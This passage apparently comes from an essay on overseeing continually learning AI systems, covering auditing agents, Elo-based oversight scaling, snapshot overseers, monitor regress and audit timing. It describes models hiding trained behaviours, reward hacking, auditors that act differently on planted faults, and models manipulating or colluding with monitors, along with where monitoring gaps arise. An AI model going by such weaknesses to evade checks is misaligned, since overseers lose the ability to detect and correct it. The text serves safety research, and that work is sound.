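McKenzie and colleagues suggest using probes as a low-compute first filter that passes doubtful cases to a monitor that uses more compute, as the commercial systems for Gemini and Claude now do. The second monitor adds knowledge and reading time, but it still does no search.

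### What investigation adds

Auditing agents are the best available test of whether search helps. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic had an agent look for a hidden fault in a model, using conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools. The model had learned to exploit the biases of automatic graders. A single investigation found the underlying cause 13% of the time. When a second agent pooled the findings of several investigations, the rate rose to 42%. More search clearly helped, but the agents still missed the cause more often than they found it, even though they knew there was something to find.

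*AuditBench* (2026) is a broader test that uses 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or a secret political loyalty. The models don't disclose the behaviour when asked. An investigating agent received different sets of tools, so its success rate measured how useful each set was. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the model many varied prompts and collected the answers. Several tools that worked well in separate tests made little difference when the agent used them. An agent has to know when to use a tool and how to interpret an ambiguous result, which a test of the tool alone doesn't measure.

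Other results support interpretability more strongly. In the tests described earlier, activation differences raised the success rate of Minder and colleagues' investigating model from 39% to 91%. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter also beat the next-best tool, but only narrowly.

The kind of training probably explains much of the difference. Minder and colleagues' tool looks for the trace that narrow training leaves. The models in *AuditBench* varied more, and their makers had trained them not to disclose their behaviour. Models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour were harder to audit than those trained on invented documents about it. Learning from experience is more like training on demonstrations, so results on the document-trained models may overstate how well auditors would do on models that keep learning.

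None of these auditors needed goals beyond the investigation, but they had to be capable language models and they needed time. This makes them poorly suited to checking every request and better suited to checking a version of the weights.

### How the capability gap affects oversight

If the monitor and the network compete, the outcome depends on how far apart they are. The Elo system, which ranks chess players, turns this into a formula. An overseer rated Δ points below its opponent wins with probability

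1 / (1 + 10^(Δ/400)).

Equal players win half the time. A deficit of 200 points leaves the overseer a 24% chance, and a deficit of 400 leaves 9%.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) applied such ratings to four games in which one language model oversees another. It found that a model's skill at a game stays very low until its general ability reaches some level, then rises with that ability, and eventually levels off. In the middle range, a more capable opponent is harder to oversee.

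Once a task reaches its upper limit, more capability gives the watched system no further advantage. A program that checks a product by multiplying its two factors already does so perfectly, and a more capable system can't make a water tank's overflow any harder to detect. Fixed monitors can therefore be enough for dangers of this kind, however capable the learner becomes.

For tasks without such a limit, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed if people bridged a gap of 400 points with a chain of overseers, each a little stronger than the one before. The success rate was 51.7% for a debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10.0% for finding a flaw deliberately hidden in code and 9.4% for a war game. The rates were lower still for stronger systems.

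These figures come from curves fitted to games in which the opponent tries to win, whereas an ordinary learner that picks up a bad habit isn't trying to hide it. The overseers also judged from the text alone, without the access a probe would have had to the opponent's own assessment of the position. How that access would change the curves is an open question.

Yampolskiy extends his claim about unpredictable capabilities to monitors that are themselves AIs, no matter how capable they are. But his arguments about forecasting don't imply the steep decline that Engels and colleagues measured or rule out a saturated task.

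### An earlier version as overseer

An earlier version of the learner could act as its overseer, and would always be close to it in capability. Byrnes considers saving a snapshot of an AI while it still behaves well, running the snapshot from time to time, and letting it veto some of the later version's actions. He thinks this may be a good idea but objects that the later version might trick or manipulate the snapshot. He also objects that the later version might have changed for the better, in which case the snapshot would hold it back, much as if people had to obey their younger selves.

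Both objections get stronger as the snapshot ages. If the learner gains 20 Elo points a week, the snapshot would beat it 24% of the time after ten weeks and 9% after 20. The snapshot would also lack concepts the learner had formed since, and might veto a good plan for that reason.

Saving a new snapshot every week keeps the gap below 20 points. But each snapshot is then used to approve the next, so the monitor gradually takes on the changes it was supposed to catch. If each weekly approval had a 2% chance of letting a harmful change through, the chance that at least one got through in a year would be 65%. The operator can also keep the original snapshot and have people review cases where its verdict differs from the recent one's. This works as long as the original can still interpret enough of the learner's behaviour to give useful verdicts.

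A snapshot is also as much an agent as the learner it came from. If the learner had a hidden goal when the operator saved the snapshot, the snapshot has that goal too.

### Who monitors the monitor

Any monitor with enough autonomy to investigate could also go wrong. Tallinn and Ngo's *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* distinguishes two ways of using AI to supervise AI. People can use AI as a tool, such as a program that imitates their ratings, or they can delegate supervision to another AI, which might then need supervision by a third, and so on.

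The tools can mistakenly reward undesirable behaviour. In one experiment, a person rewarded a simulated robot for grasping a ball, and the robot learned to hold its claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping. In other experiments, people trained a program to imitate their ratings. After they stopped supplying new ratings, the learners eventually found undesirable behaviour that the program still rated highly. Tallinn and Ngo conclude that such tools probably need continual human feedback as the AI moves into new areas. The probes in the ETH and Tübingen experiment likewise failed because they were frozen.

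Using another AI as the supervisor avoids some of these problems because it can adapt. But adding more supervisors doesn't necessarily make the system safer. If each of ten supervisors in a chain is right 95% of the time and all of them have to be right, the chain works about 60% of the time. Tallinn and Ngo think debate between two AIs is promising, but they note that it also depends on how accurately people can judge accusations of deception.

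The regress can stop if the supervisor's findings are easier to check than to make. An auditing agent might spend a day discovering that a programming model deletes files when a request mentions a certain folder. It can then give the request to a person, who can run it in a minute. The auditor's goals don't matter for that finding, because the person can see the result directly. A certificate gives a proof checker the same advantage.

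If an auditor reports no faults, the network may be safe, or the auditor may have been careless, incapable or dishonest, and the report alone doesn't show which. Operators can estimate how often an auditor misses faults by planting them in some models, as *AuditBench* does, without telling the auditor which models have them. This estimate could be wrong if the auditor recognises the planted faults and behaves differently on real ones.

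Operators can also limit what an auditor can do. Lu and Bengio describe a monitor that receives copies of an agent's actions through a one-way channel. It can't question the agent, change the agent's inputs or leave messages that the agent could read, and it reports to people by a separate route. Such a monitor can't collude by replying to the agent, although the material it reads could still be designed to mislead it. An auditor that has to run tests needs more freedom, but only to work on an isolated copy of the network.

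### Investigating offline and checking live

These results suggest dividing the work between agents and simple checkers. The operator saves the weights at intervals, and auditing agents search each copy for new dangers. When they find one, people check the evidence, collect labelled examples and fit a probe or write a rule, which then runs on every request. Yampolskiy writes that a system has to stop learning before anyone can assess its state. A saved copy meets that requirement while the original keeps learning, but the assessment then describes a version that is already out of date.

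Two time limits restrict how fast the network may learn. For dangers the operator already knows about, resetting the threshold must take less time than the false-positive rate takes to double as the network learns. If the rate doubled in a minute and a reset took five, the resets could not keep up. A program can reset the threshold on its own using stored prompts, so even hourly updates may be manageable if each one is small.

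Responding to new dangers takes much longer. In the worst case, a harmful habit appears just after the operator has saved a copy of the model. If the operator saves a copy every 24 hours, the investigation takes 12 hours, and building and testing a new probe takes four, the habit goes unmonitored for 40 hours. In that time, a model updated every five hours goes through eight versions, and a product with 400 million requests a day handles more than 660 million requests.

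That calculation assumes that the first investigation succeeds. If each daily investigation has the 42% success rate of Anthropic's pooled investigations, the chance of missing the habit five days in a row is about 7%, provided the failures are independent. They probably aren't, because an auditor that overlooks something one day is likely to overlook it the next for the same reason.

The arrangement fails when new dangers appear faster than auditors can find them, or when a single undetected case does irreversible damage. Running more auditors in parallel helps with the first problem up to a point. For the second, the operator can withhold each new version of the network from users until it has been audited. In the example, users would then have weights that are at least 16 hours old, a delay that would be acceptable for many products.

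A controller adapting to a damaged wing must use what it learns within seconds, which leaves no time for any audit. Operators of such systems have to rely on fixed limits like those NASA placed on its F-15 network.
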